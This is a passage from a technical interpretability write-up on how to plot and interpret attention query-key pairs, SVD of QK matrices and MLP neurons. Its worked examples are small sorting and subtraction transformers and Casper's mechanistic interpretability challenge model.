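Adding a vector $v$ to every key adds $q\cdot v$ to every logit of the query $q$. Here, that adds 6 to A's logits and 0 to B's. Softmax cancels a constant added to a whole row, so the two versions of the head behave identically. But in the second version the three highest pairs all belong to A. One of them is A with the key (0, 1), which gets 6 per cent of A's attention but ranks above B's best pairs, which get 47 per cent. Apart from any penalty on large weights, the training loss is the same for both versions, so it doesn't determine which one we'll find in a trained model.

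Subtracting each row's mean makes the rows comparable again. A's row becomes −1.33, 0.67, 0.67 and B's becomes 0.67, −1.33, 0.67, whichever version we start from. The mean should cover the keys that the query can attend to, which for pairs saved from real sequences are the unmasked positions in the same sequence. For a table over a 50,000-token vocabulary, most of the mean comes from tokens absent from any given context, and there is no obviously right set of keys to average over.

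*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) uses a similar measure called relative attention, which is a key's logit minus the mean of the *other* keys' logits. With $m$ keys, this equals the row-centred logit multiplied by $m/(m-1)$, so the order within a row is the same. Relative attention is always positive for a key that gets more than an equal share of the attention, $1/m$, but a key with positive relative attention can get less than that. For example, with logits of 5, 2 and −4, the second key is above the mean of 1 but gets less than 5 per cent of the attention, because the first key gets nearly all of it.

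Subtracting the column means as well would be a mistake, because softmax doesn't cancel them. If a key has a high logit for every query, every query attends to it. The heads that find the largest of four numbers work almost entirely this way, so subtracting the column means from their token table would remove the mechanism and leave only minor effects in the plot.

Centring the rows does not remove the effect of query length. Doubling the length of a query vector doubles the spread of its row and concentrates its attention on fewer keys. Long queries therefore fill both ends of a combined list. Listing the top few keys for each query avoids this, but it gives equal space to queries for which the head has hardly any preference.

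### A head that sorts numbers

In a project for a four-day bootcamp in January 2023, Qi and Zhong used a row-adjusted heatmap to explain a transformer that sorts lists. The model has one layer with one attention head, no MLP, and a 56-dimensional residual stream. In the version with the clearest explanation, the input is ten different numbers between 0 and 14 in any order, followed by a separator. The model outputs the same numbers in increasing order, one at a time. At each step, the query comes from the last number output, and the keys that matter come from the unsorted list.

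They computed the attention logit for every pair of numbers and plotted one heatmap for each query position. They shifted each row so that its maximum was 0 and cut off everything below −99. These logits are not yet divided by $\sqrt{56}$, so −99 corresponds to about −13 after scaling, or a weight about two millionths of the top key's. The cut-off therefore hides nothing that affects attention. A cut-off like this is worth using in any plot of low pairs, because a colour scale that runs down to −1,000 would use most of its range to show differences between negligible weights.

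The heatmap is roughly upper-triangular. Keys larger than the query have high attention logits, and among them the smaller keys have the highest. Suppose the list contains 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12, and the model has just output 5. The head gives most of its attention to 7. To see what the head passes on, Qi and Zhong computed the output logits for each number as if the head attended only to that number. Each number mostly raised its own logit, so the model outputs 7. The key's position has little effect on the attention logits. A later query position shifts them somewhat towards larger numbers, but the heatmap stays roughly upper-triangular.

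The heatmap also departs from this rule. For a query $q$, the key $q$ itself gets more attention than keys of $q+6$ or more. A list contains ten different numbers out of fifteen, so it can skip at most five, and the next number is never more than $q+6$. Getting $q+7$ wrong therefore wouldn't matter, but the next number is $q+6$ in nine of the 3,003 sets. One of these is 0, 6, 7, 8 and so on up to 14, and the input with the highest loss was an ordering of this set, as the heatmap would lead one to expect. The model still sorted it correctly. Qi and Zhong suspect that this is because every set appeared in training, which suggests that the triangular rule isn't all the model learned.

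The rule also depends on the list having no repeats. If a list can contain two 5s, the next number after 5 may be 5 again, and a filter for larger keys would skip it. Qi and Zhong trained the same kind of model on lists with repeats, using the numbers 0 to 9. Its heatmap was fairly even for numbers up to 4 and partly triangular above that. They think the model mixes two methods but are "not 100% sure". The model sorted 98.6 per cent of random lists correctly. A variant whose query did not depend on the last number output reached 100 per cent, so the triangular pattern seems to have hurt accuracy there.

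### Ranked lists

A heatmap is unreadable when the vocabulary is large, so we have to list the keys with the highest and lowest logits instead. In *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections*, McCormick made such lists for the first four layers of BERT, a language model in which each token can attend to tokens both before and after it. He multiplied a word's embedding by $W_{QK}$ and looked for the vocabulary words closest to the result. For one head, "dog" gave "hot", "watch", "guard" and "guide", and "drive" gave "disk" and "flash". These words seem to be ones that would show which sense of "dog" or "drive" is meant.

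The same head gave "li", "mis" and "semi" for "wolf", and the lists for many other words make no more sense. With 48 heads and lists of 15 words each, some sensible lists could turn up by chance, and computing the lists from a shuffled $W_{QK}$ would show how often. In many heads the top entries were special tokens that mark a blank to fill in or the start or end of a text, so those lists show little about the word itself.

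McCormick also ranked by cosine similarity, which divides out the length of each key embedding. The model doesn't do this, so the ranking can be wrong. If the query side gives (1, 0), a key embedding of (1, 0) has a cosine of 1 and a logit of 1, while (3, 3) has a lower cosine, 0.71, but a higher logit, 3. His method also leaves out position vectors, so the lists correspond to a token–token table with all key embeddings scaled to the same length.

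Elhage and colleagues published lists that fix a key token and show the query tokens with the largest entries in its column. These lists are useful for finding where a head would copy a particular word. But each list compares different queries, so its ranking depends on the choice of row normalisation, unlike the ranking in a list of keys for one query.

### Queries and keys on one scatter plot

A heatmap is hard to read with too many tokens, and a ranked list shows one query at a time. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead makes one scatter plot per attention head, showing the queries and keys from many sentences together as dots. Ideally, a query would lie close to the keys it attends to.

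Without some preparation, closeness in the plot often doesn't reflect attention. In the second version of the toy head, after we added (3, 0) to the keys, all three keys lie within 19 degrees of A's direction and at least 71 degrees from B's. B would appear to attend to nothing nearby, though its attention is exactly as concentrated as A's. Adding the same vector to every key changes these angles but leaves attention unchanged, so Yeh and colleagues shift the keys until the average key coincides with the average query. In the toy head, this gives the same plot for both versions.

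| Angle from | Key (0, 1) | Key (1, 0) | Key (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76° | 14° | 45° |
| B | 14° | 76° | 45° |

Each query is now farthest from the key with the least attention. Distance doesn't match attention perfectly, because A gives (1, 0) and (1, 1) equal attention but lies much closer to one of them. We can't shift the queries freely, because adding $v$ to every query would add $v\cdot k_j$ to the logit of each key $k_j$, which changes the attention weights.

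A second adjustment rescales the queries and keys. In GPT-2, keys were longer than queries by 4.59 on average, and without rescaling, the queries could form a tiny cluster among widely scattered keys. Multiplying every query by a number $c$ and dividing every key by $c$ leaves all the dot products unchanged. Yeh and colleagues choose the $c$ that makes distance track the dot product most closely, giving more weight to pairs that are close together. After both adjustments, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.938 for the heads of BERT and −0.792 for those of GPT-2, where −1 would mean that a shorter distance always goes with a higher logit.

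Drawing a scatter plot still requires reducing 64 dimensions to two or three. Yeh and colleagues offer PCA and two nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, which try to keep neighbours together but can distort everything else. The correlations were between dot products and cosine distances, so they don't measure the effect of this reduction. One of the experts who tried the tool asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Some of the patterns held up when Yeh and colleagues compared them with the attention weights in individual sentences. Several heads in one layer of BERT appeared as spirals, with position in the sentence increasing from the outside inwards, and those heads attended to the next token. Heads whose dots formed small clumps had tighter positional patterns. But the position vectors given to a transformer may already lie on a helix, and several experts wondered how much of a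 spiral comes from that.

In a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, they found one head that arranged patches by brightness and another by hue. In the plot of a third head, each patch's query was right next to its own key and far from everything else, and each patch attended only to itself. For this head they also checked the weights, and the query and key matrices had a correlation of 0.94. This is stronger evidence than the scatter plot alone, since two nearly equal matrices would give each token a similar query and key on any input.

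These plots combine about 200 sentences, so a query from one sentence may appear next to a key from another, even though the head never compares them. Distances between two queries, or between two keys, have no direct meaning for attention.

### Which directions make a pair match

None of these plots shows *why* a pair has a high logit. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) made an early attempt to show this with a tool called the neuron view. For a selected token, it displays the 64 entries of the query, the 64 entries of each key, their elementwise products, the sum of those products, and the attention weight. In one GPT-2 head, attention decreased with distance, and a few of the 64 entries seemed to account for most of the decrease.

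Like the coordinates of the residual stream, these entries have no special meaning individually, since rotating a head's queries and keys together changes no dot product. Singular value decomposition gives a description that doesn't depend on such a rotation, because it starts from the QK matrix:

$$W_{QK}=\sum_k\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^{\top},\qquad x^{\top}W_{QK}\,y=\sum_k\sigma_k\,(x\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot y)$$

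The $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $v_k$, and the singular values $\sigma_k$ are positive. Each $u_k$ is a direction on the query side, and $v_k$ is the matching direction on the key side. Together they add a large positive amount to a token pair's attention logit when both projections are large with the same sign, and a large negative amount when the signs differ. To plot each pair of directions, we list the tokens with the most positive and most negative $e_a\cdot u_k$ beside those with the most positive and most negative $e_b\cdot v_k$. A head with queries of length 32 has at most 32 such pairs of directions.

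One can also apply singular value decomposition to a token table, as Gross and colleagues did for their models that find the largest of four numbers. The first singular value was about 7,800 and the second about 13. The first query-side singular vector was nearly constant, at about 0.124 for every token, and the first key-side vector rose steadily with the number. A rising list of 64 values, one per key token, therefore replaces most of the 4,096-entry table.

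Franco and colleagues tested when singular vectors correspond to features the model uses by building a toy model whose features they knew. It stores 20 features as directions in a 10-dimensional space, and they trained its one head to attend when a chosen feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value, with $u$ pointing along the query feature and $v$ along the key feature. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to match, all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors. They also proved that for one pair the match is exact if the features point evenly in all directions. When they made the directions as uneven as those they estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75.

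Nobody can check a language model's features directly, so they tested the prediction that, if singular vectors match features, a few terms of the sum should account for most of a pair's relative attention. They looked at heads in GPT-2 and the small model Pythia-160M, on sentences that the model has to complete with the right one of two names. In Pythia, one to four terms were usually enough to reach the full relative attention, and randomly rotating the singular vectors removed this concentration. The count makes the concentration look a little stronger than it is, because terms can be negative. If the contributions are 6, 3, −2 and −1, the total is 6, so the first term alone reaches the total even though all four contribute. The rotation test is better evidence because it doesn't rely on that count.

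The largest contributions often came from some of the smallest singular values. A term with a large singular value can have no effect on attention if it is the same for every key. Suppose $\sigma_1=10$, the query's projection is 1, and every key's projection is 3. This term adds 30 to every logit in the row, and softmax cancels it. If $\sigma_2=1$, the query's projection is 2, and the key projection is 2 for one key and 0 for the others, that key's logit gains 4, which multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 55. Plotting only the top two singular directions, as one might with PCA, could therefore miss everything that determines where the head attends. It is better to compute the terms for real query-key pairs, subtract each term's average over the other keys, and plot the terms that remain large.

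Singular vectors, like the eigenvectors of a bilinear MLP, have to be perpendicular even if the features aren't. When two singular values are equal, any rotation of their singular vectors within the plane they span is equally valid. This happens in the toy head with queries A and B, because its logit is a plain dot product and both singular values are 1. Franco and colleagues also found that some features share directions when a head has more features than dimensions.

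We can avoid choosing directions ourselves by starting from a property we already care about. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) constructs a matrix from queries and keys that isolates the effect of matching on one chosen property. The matrix's leading singular vectors give the directions for that property in query space and key space. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) starts from a single pair of tokens instead. It uses the QK matrix's singular vectors to propose candidate signals, then keeps only those that cause the head to attend to that pair. Other methods split the attention logit into features learned by a separate network.

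### What a high pair leaves out

A pair can have a high entry in a table without ever occurring. In the sorting model, 6 is among the best keys for the query 5, but the entry has no effect if the list has no 6. The whole row for the query 14 is irrelevant, because 14 can only be the last number in the sorted list and the model has nothing left to output. This problem is much larger for a language model, since most pairs of tokens in a vocabulary rarely share a context. Counting how often each pair occurs in real text and marking the rare ones on the plot is an easy way to avoid explaining behaviour that doesn't exist.

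The attention a key gets depends just as much on the logits of the other keys. Suppose a largest-of-four model gets the input 40, 20, 20, 20, and the logit rises by 1.236 for each step up in number. The logit of 40 is then nearly 25 above the rest, and it gets practically all the attention. With 40, 39, 39, 39, it gets only about 53 per cent, although its own logit is the same. In many GPT-2 heads, the competing key is the first token of the text. Vig suggests that it serves as a default when the pattern a head responds to is absent. In such a head, the first token can top the ranking for most queries and push the pairs of interest further down. Yeh and colleagues let users hide it, which reveals the weaker pairs but exaggerates how much attention they get.

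Finally, a high-logit pair doesn't show what the head passes on, and Yeh and colleagues say they don't yet know how to show value vectors alongside queries and keys. Qi and Zhong trained another sorting model, with attention that runs in both directions, which relies almost entirely on what the head passes on. It takes a list of up to ten numbers from 0 to 9, with repeats allowed, and outputs the whole sorted list at once. For most positions, its attention logits are almost equal for the numbers 0 to 8, so a plot of high and low pairs looks nearly blank.

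The sorting happens in the output logits. Up to a common scale and tilt, each number $a$ in the list adds $\min(0,a-x)$ to the logit of every candidate $x$, which penalises candidates larger than $a$. The start-of-text token adds an amount proportional to $x$, and its share of the attention grows with the position being filled. For position $k$, counting from 0, the total is

$$f_k(x)=\sum_i\min(0,a_i-x)+(k+0.5)\,x$$

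For the list 8, 3, $f_0$ is largest at 3 in the first position, with $f_0(3)=1.5$ and $f_0(8)=-1$. In the second position, $f_1(3)=4.5$, $f_1(8)=7$ and $f_1(9)=6.5$, so the model outputs 8. The only strong pattern in its attention logits is that the start token's logit rises with position. Even that is easier to see after exponentiating, because the ratio of the start token's weight to that of the numbers is nearly linear in position. The model made no errors in the initial tests, but sorted two of a further million lists wrongly.

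## How do the plots explain a model that subtracts two-digit numbers?

The sorting models have no MLP, so it was enough to plot their attention and what each head passes on. Evan Anders trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons, so explaining it also requires plotting the MLP. The model subtracts whole numbers from 0 to 99, each of which is a single token. It should output a plus sign and then 30 for "46 − 16 =", and a minus sign and then 30 for "16 − 46 =". A result of zero counts as positive. Anders explained how the model predicts the sign in one blog post and how it predicts the number in a second, *2 digit subtraction*, dated 22 December 2023.

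There are 10,000 possible problems, so a heatmap with $a$ on one axis and $b$ on the other can show all of them. The model predicts the answer's sign at the `=` token and the number at the next token, which is the sign. This gives two sets of MLP inputs, one for predicting the sign and one for predicting the number.

### The logits for plus and minus

Anders first checked that nearly all of the variation in the sign logits comes from the MLP, then plotted the two logits. The plus logit is about 20 wherever $a$ is greater than $b$, and falls steadily as $b$ rises above $a$. The minus logit is about 0 wherever $a$ is greater than $b$, and rises steadily as $b$ rises above $a$. Adding the two heatmaps cancels the slopes. Either heatmap alone is enough here, although plotting a single logit can mislead, as we saw earlier. If the two logits always add up to about 20, their difference is about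 twice the plus logit minus 20, so each heatmap shows the same pattern as the difference.

The output weights explain the symmetry. For each token, the 512 neurons' output weights form a vector, and the vectors for plus and minus point in nearly opposite directions, at an angle of about $0.83\pi$ (149 degrees). Most of the neurons that matter for the sign therefore raise one logit while lowering the other.

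The next heatmaps go back one step further, to the neurons' pre-activations, meaning their values before ReLU. Apart from a bias, each of these heatmaps shows the MLP input along one row of $W_{in}$. Some neurons have stripes that repeat as $a$ or $b$ increases. Neuron 17 instead has a smooth slope much like that of the minus logit, and a simple formula fits it well:

$$n_{17}\approx-0.024\,(a-b)+0.126$$

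For 46 − 16, this gives −0.594, which ReLU turns into 0. For 16 − 46, it gives 0.846, which ReLU leaves unchanged. For 99 − 0, the pre-activation is much lower (−2.25), but the activation is again 0. ReLU therefore removes any information about how far $a$ is above $b$, so the logits are flat on that side.

### Plus is the default

Anders sums up the algorithm roughly as follows:

$$\ell_+\approx\beta_+-m\max(0,\,b-a),\qquad \ell_-\approx\beta_-+m\max(0,\,b-a)$$

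The constants $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ are the baseline logits, and $m$ is a positive slope. To estimate the baselines, Anders set the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ to zero, which gave 18.6 for plus and 6.21 for minus. With no information about the two numbers, the model always predicts plus, which is correct for 50.5 per cent of problems because $a$ is at least as large as $b$ in 5,050 of the 10,000.

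Suppose $m$ is 1, just to make the arithmetic easy. For 46 − 16, the plus logit stays at 18.6 and the minus logit at 6.21, so the model predicts plus. For 16 − 46, the plus logit falls by 30 to −11.4 and the minus logit rises by 30 to 36.2, so the model predicts minus.

The formula gives wrong answers closer to the boundary. For 16 − 17, the logits would be 17.6 and 7.21, and the model would answer plus. The gap between the logits is 12.4 at $a=b$ and shrinks by only $2m$ with each step, so $m$ would have to exceed 6.2 to get 16 − 17 right. The plus logit for 0 − 99 would then be about −600. A likelier explanation is that the slope begins before $b$ reaches $a$. The fit for neuron 17 crosses zero at $a-b=5.25$, so the neuron is already slightly active for 20 − 16. Other neurons can switch on at other points, and together they would produce a rounded bend instead of a sharp corner at $a=b$.

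The baselines are also only approximate. The minus logit is about 0 on the heatmap when $a$ is greater than $b$, but 6.21 when the embeddings are zero. Zero is an arbitrary replacement here too, so the two values needn't agree. The full model gets the sign wrong on about 1.5 per cent of problems, or roughly 150. If the account of the boundary is right, most of these errors should lie close to the diagonal $a=b$, which a heatmap of them could test.

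### Testing the sign explanation

To find the neurons that matter for the sign, Anders fitted $c_1(a-b)+c_2$ to every neuron's pre-activation and picked those with $|c_1|$ above 0.001. A slope of 0.001 changes the pre-activation by about 0.2 over the full range of problems. Of the 512 neurons, 270 passed the threshold.

| Change to the model | Loss on the sign | Accuracy on the sign |
|---|---|---|
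| None | 0.068 | 98.5% |
| Set the 270 neurons to zero | 3.79 | 12.7% |
| Set the other 242 neurons to zero | 0.069 | 98.53% |
| Replace all 512 pre-activations with their linear fits | 0.080 | 97.93% |

The 12.7 per cent is harder to interpret than it seems, because a model that knew nothing about the two numbers could still get about half the signs right by always answering plus. Zeroing the 270 neurons must therefore have done more than remove the comparison of $a$ with $b$. Perhaps these neurons also keep the sign logits above the number logits, so without them the model may often output a number where a sign should be. Mean ablation would have kept the constant part of their output and removed only the comparison.

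The last row of the table is better evidence. The linear fits contain no stripes and depend on $a$ and $b$ only through $a-b$, yet accuracy drops by only about half a percentage point. So 1,024 fitted numbers can replace 512 heatmaps of 10,000 cells each. The test kept the model's own ReLU and output weights, so it doesn't directly check the simplified formula for the logits.

### Where the difference comes from

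For the MLP to receive $a-b$, attention has to bring both numbers to the equals sign. Anders plotted histograms of the attention weights at that position. Head 1 attends to $b$ and never to $a$, and head 2 does the reverse. Head 0 gives about 0.6 of its attention to $b$ and 0.1 to $a$, while head 3 gives about 0.6 to $a$ and 0.1 to $b$. Heads 0 and 3 split the remaining 0.3 about evenly between the subtraction sign and the equals sign, which adds a constant to the MLP input.

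Subtraction then needs only opposite slopes. If the heads that attend to $a$ add $-sa$ to a neuron's pre-activation, and the heads that attend to $b$ add $sb$, the neuron receives $s(b-a)$. Anders plotted what each head would add to neuron 17 for every number it might attend to. The plots were roughly straight lines, sloping one way for heads 0 and 1 and the other way for heads 2 and 3. The details are uncertain because *2 digit subtraction* reports a "subtle bug" in this calculation, but the corrected version still shows a mainly linear contribution to neuron 17. The ablations and the linear replacement don't rely on this calculation because they use the neurons directly.

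Anders plotted attention weights but not the attention logits of key-query pairs. A table of those logits would be small because the query at the equals sign is the same for every problem. Each head needs only 100 logits for the possible values of $a$, 100 for the possible values of $b$, and one each for the subtraction sign and the equals sign. If head 2's logits for $a$ are all about the same and far above the rest, the head selects by position, regardless of the number there. A histogram of attention weights can show this for a head whose weight is always close to 1, but it can't show which numbers change the weights of heads 0 and 3. Those changes matter because the straight-line argument assumes constant weights. If head 3 gave more attention to larger values of $a$, its contribution would be a curve.

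### Sorting the two numbers first

At the next position, the model has to output the absolute difference, and the heads behave differently. Heads 1 and 2 spread their attention roughly evenly over all the tokens. Head 3 attends to the larger number and head 0 to the smaller. In both 46 − 16 and 16 − 46, head 3 attends to 46 and head 0 to 16. The MLP therefore receives nearly the same input for both problems and doesn't need a separate method for negative results.

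In *2 digit subtraction*, Anders tested this by removing the attention of heads 1 and 2 and making heads 0 and 3 attend entirely to the number the rule picks out. The loss fell from 0.0181 to 0.0168, so the rule works a little better than the attention it replaced.

That leaves open how head 3 finds the larger number. It could compare the numbers directly, with an attention logit that rises with the number, as in the models that find the largest of four. Or it could use the sign the model has just output. The larger number is always first after a plus and second after a minus, so the head would only need to choose a position based on the sign. Anders writes the rule in terms of the sign token, but both methods lead to the same attention weights whenever the sign is correct.

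A table of key-query pairs would show whether the head compares the numbers or uses the sign. It would have about 400 entries per head, since there are only two possible queries, one for plus and one for minus. If the head compares numbers, the logits should rise with the number similarly for both queries, and if it uses the sign, the preferred position should change with the query. Another test would be to give the model "46 − 16 = −", which has the wrong sign, and see whether head 3 attends to 46 or 16.

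### How waves can subtract

When head 0 or head 3 attends to a number, it adds some amount to each neuron's pre-activation. *2 digit subtraction* plots this amount against the numbers from 0 to 99. Some of the curves are nearly straight lines, but many are waves, with most of their strength near frequencies of 0.33, 0.39 and 0.48 cycles per number, which correspond to periods of about 3.0, 2.6 and 2.1 numbers.

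Call the larger number $x$ and the smaller $y$. A neuron's pre-activation is then approximately

$$\text{linear part}+A_1\cos(\omega x+\phi_1)+A_2\cos(\omega y+\phi_2)$$

where $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the neuron's main frequency, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the heights of the waves, and $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ shift them along. This is a sum of one wave in $x$ and one in $y$, and it doesn't yet depend on the difference between them.

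ReLU combines the two waves. Suppose both have a height of 1, and consider only their peaks and troughs, where each cosine is +1 or −1. The sum is 2 when both are at a peak, 0 when one is at a peak and the other at a trough, and −2 when both are at a trough. After ReLU, only the first case is above zero, as in the AND gate. At these four points we can write the result exactly:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(C_x+C_y)=\tfrac12\left(1+C_x+C_y+C_xC_y\right)$$

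where $C_x$ and $C_y$ are the two cosines. Between the peaks and troughs this is only a rough approximation, but ReLU still produces a product of the two waves that wasn't there before. The product is useful because

$$\cos\omega x\,\cos\omega y=\tfrac12\left[\cos\omega(x-y)+\cos\omega(x+y)\right]$$

The model needs the first term, which depends on the difference, but the second term depends on the sum and must be cancelled. A second neuron with both waves shifted by a quarter of a cycle would produce $\sin\omega x\,\sin\omega y$, which contains the same difference term and the sum term with the opposite sign. Adding the two neurons' outputs leaves only $\cos\omega(x-y)$.

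The output weights also form waves across the number tokens, and for an oscillating neuron their frequency matches the neuron's own. They can therefore turn the difference into a score for each candidate answer $c$. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) gives the identity for modular subtraction:

$$\cos\omega(a-b-c)=\cos\omega(a-b)\cos\omega c+\sin\omega(a-b)\sin\omega c$$

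This is largest when $c=a-b$. One wave by itself would give nearly the same score to many candidates, so the model needs several. For 46 − 16, three waves of equal height at the three frequencies would give these totals:

| Candidate answer | Sum of the three waves |
|---|---|
| 30 | 3.00 |
| 29 or 31 | −2.24 |
| 28 or 32 | 0.62 |
| 76 or 84 | 2.23 |

The waves separate 30 from its neighbours clearly, but 76 and 84 come fairly close. The linear neurons may help. Their output weights change slowly, with about one cycle from 0 to 99, so they can give small answers higher logits than large ones without distinguishing 30 from 31. When both numbers are small and close together, one of these neurons, neuron 17, raises the logits of small answers and lowers those in the middle. It also raises the logits of large answers, which Anders thinks may be a mistake in what the model learned.

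### Which steps of the number explanation hold up

*2 digit subtraction* tests the explanation by replacing successive parts of the model's calculation with simpler formulas.

| Replacement | Loss on the number | Accuracy on the number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0181 | 99.94% |
| Head contributions replaced by lines and waves | 0.0341 | 99.68% |
| Pre-activations replaced by lines and waves | 0.0222 | 99.92% |
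| Activations replaced by linear parts and products of waves | 2.496 | 19.79% |
| The same, with the products multiplied by $2\pi$ | 0.091 | 98.79% |

In the second row, each wave also includes some strength at the frequencies on either side of its main one. Leaving those out raised the loss more than tenfold. The third row is simpler and uses one main frequency per neuron. Anders fitted it only to problems where $a$ is greater than $b$, then copied the values to the problems with the numbers swapped. With these values, the model makes about two extra errors in 10,000. This strongly supports both the wave description and the idea that the model reuses one calculation for positive and negative results.

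The explanation of the step through ReLU is much weaker. If the formula for the activations were right, the fitted version should work without adjustment, but it gets four out of five problems wrong. Multiplying the products by $2\pi$ corrects most of these errors, so the products do seem to carry the information the output weights use. But the explanation doesn't predict this factor. The fit may leave out other terms that ReLU produces, and the larger products may compensate for them. Anders was "not completely satisfied" with this step either.

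The last step has partial support. Anders plotted the logits for the answers 0, 25, 50 and 75, and each heatmap varies only with $a-b$. If the terms that depend on $a+b$ did not cancel, they would add stripes running the other way. Anders suggests that the neurons' phases make them cancel, but ran out of time to check. Nanda and colleagues did a similar check on their modular addition model by projecting the neurons' activations onto the output directions for each main frequency. They got approximately multiples of $\cos\omega(a+b)$ and $\sin\omega(a+b)$, the terms their algorithm requires. For subtraction, the same projection should give waves in $a-b$ and almost nothing in $a+b$.

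Anders was about 85 per cent confident of having found the right algorithm for subtraction. The tests justify more confidence than that in the account of attention and pre-activations, but less in the account of how ReLU and the output weights turn the pre-activations into an answer.

### Oscillating neurons in other arithmetic models

Two models can use the same kinds of waves and still have quite different weights. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* found that models trained on modular addition and modular subtraction both had embeddings made of a few frequencies. But transferring transformer layers trained on subtraction to a new model didn't help it learn other arithmetic, or even subtraction again. So a plot that shows waves in the embedding doesn't establish how the rest of the model uses them.

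Similar neurons appear in Llama, a family of large language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) plots neuron activations as grids for questions such as which time is four hours after 18:00. The neurons have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. One with a period of 10 is active for both 06:00 and 16:00. It shows a consistent pattern across hours, months and weekdays, though none of these repeats every ten steps. The subtraction model's periods have no such connection with decimal digits. Its numbers are 100 separate tokens, and ten has no special role in its task.

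Llama can also multiply two patterns without ReLU, because each of its neurons computes the product of two quantities. In one neuron, the first quantity is large when the starting time is a multiple of five, and the second is large when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. Their product is large only when both conditions hold, as for six hours after 15:00. In ordinary addition, however, both quantities depended on both numbers in every neuron that *Arithmetic in the Wild* examined, so the two inputs don't separate as neatly.

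*Modular Arithmetic* suggests that some neurons with a period of five may really be detecting the units digit, since a number's remainder after division by five depends only on that digit. The hypothesis comes from a small set of heatmaps. If it is right, the neurons are part of a digit-by-digit method, closer to the one in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, whose small models process a number from highest digit to lowest.

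Large models can also get the sign and the size of a result right or wrong separately. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) found that when $a$ is smaller than $b$, pretrained language models often output the correct number but leave out the minus sign. A simple classifier trained on their hidden states could still tell positive results from negative ones. This error resembles a default of plus, but that doesn't show that these models use the same mechanism. In Anders's model, a missing minus sign would mean that the linear neurons hadn't raised the minus logit enough, whereas in a large model the cause could lie anywhere between the hidden states and the output.

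## Why did two analyses of the same transformer reach different explanations?

Anders knew from the start that the model's task was subtraction. In February 2023, Stephen Casper set a harder problem, which he discussed later that year in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. He trained a one-layer transformer on a rule he had made up and asked people to recover the rule from the weights. He thought interpretability researchers too often picked tasks that suited their methods, so he chose this one himself. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn published an analysis of the model in May 2023, and Rick Goldstein published another later that year. The two analyses plotted many of the same quantities but gave different explanations of what the model had learned.

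### The hidden rule

The model takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, each from 0 to 112, followed by a third token that never changes, and outputs 0 or 1. It has eight attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream, with no LayerNorm. Casper trained it on about half of the 12,769 pairs. The model labels 98.6 per cent of all pairs correctly, so it gets about 180 wrong.

The rule starts from a score that depends only on $x$:

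$$z=\left(\lfloor x^{1.5}\rfloor \bmod 8\right)-5$$

It adds 3 if $x^2<200\sqrt y$ and subtracts 2 if $y^2<600\sqrt x$. If the score is then below −3 and $y<133-x$, it adds 5.5. The label is 1 if the final score is zero or more.

The labels can be laid out in a grid with a row for each $x$ and with $y$ running from left to right. The remainder after division by 8 jumps from row to row, while the boundaries of the three inequalities are two curves and a straight line across the grid. Row 100 is all 0, row 101 is all 1, and row 102 is 0 up to $y=77$ and 1 from there on. In total, 43 rows have a single label and 70 have one or two cutoffs where the label changes. Always answering 0 would be right for about 57 per cent of pairs, which is the baseline for the percentages below.

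### An AND gate on two directions

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, saw no pattern in the queries and keys, so they fixed every head's attention weights at their averages over all pairs. The heads still carried information about both numbers to the third position, but always in the same proportions. This altered model gave the same label as the original for 92.9 per cent of pairs, and they concluded that the variation in attention was mostly noise.

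Next they plotted the MLP inputs on the first two principal components and coloured the dots by the model's label. Although PCA ignores the labels, the plot already separated the two groups. Two straight lines marked off the 1s. If $z$ is now the MLP input, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the directions that belong to the two lines, the model's answer is approximately

$$\text{label}=1\quad\text{if}\quad \alpha\cdot z>\theta_\alpha\ \text{ and }\ \beta\cdot z>\theta_\beta$$

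This is an AND gate like the earlier one-neuron example, but in a trained model. It reproduces 97.4 per cent of the full model's labels.

The 1s occupy a corner with two sides, but the unembedding can separate the labels only along a flat boundary, so the MLP has the fairly simple job of straightening the corner. A plot of the residual stream after the MLP showed a straight boundary. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn describe the task as basically solved before the MLP, which is a slight overstatement. In *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, Goldstein (2023) fitted a linear classifier to the same MLP inputs, and it predicted only 85.2 per cent of the model's labels. Goldstein was surprised by the low figure because the PCA plot looks so clear, but a single flat boundary can't follow both sides of a corner.

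With attention fixed, one can trace the two directions back to the numbers. The MLP input is a constant plus one vector for $x$ and one for $y$, so

$$\alpha\cdot z=c+a(x)+a'(y)$$

and $\beta\cdot z$ splits in the same way. Four lists of numbers and two thresholds therefore give a label for every pair. These labels agree with the fixed-attention model on 97.9 per cent of pairs and with the full model on 91.5 per cent. One of the lists rises roughly with $y$, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no equation in them. They concluded that the model had learned the shapes on the grid by heart, filling in unseen pairs from the ones it was trained on. If it never learned Casper's rule, nobody can read the rule off its weights.

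### Testing the AND gate by causal scrubbing

To test this account, they used a method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Any hypothesis about how a model works implies that some activations are interchangeable. If all that matters about $\alpha\cdot z$ is which side of the threshold it falls on, we can replace it with its value from any other input on the same side, and the model should do just as well. Causal scrubbing is a form of resampling ablation that makes every swap the hypothesis allows, choosing replacements at random from the permitted inputs, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

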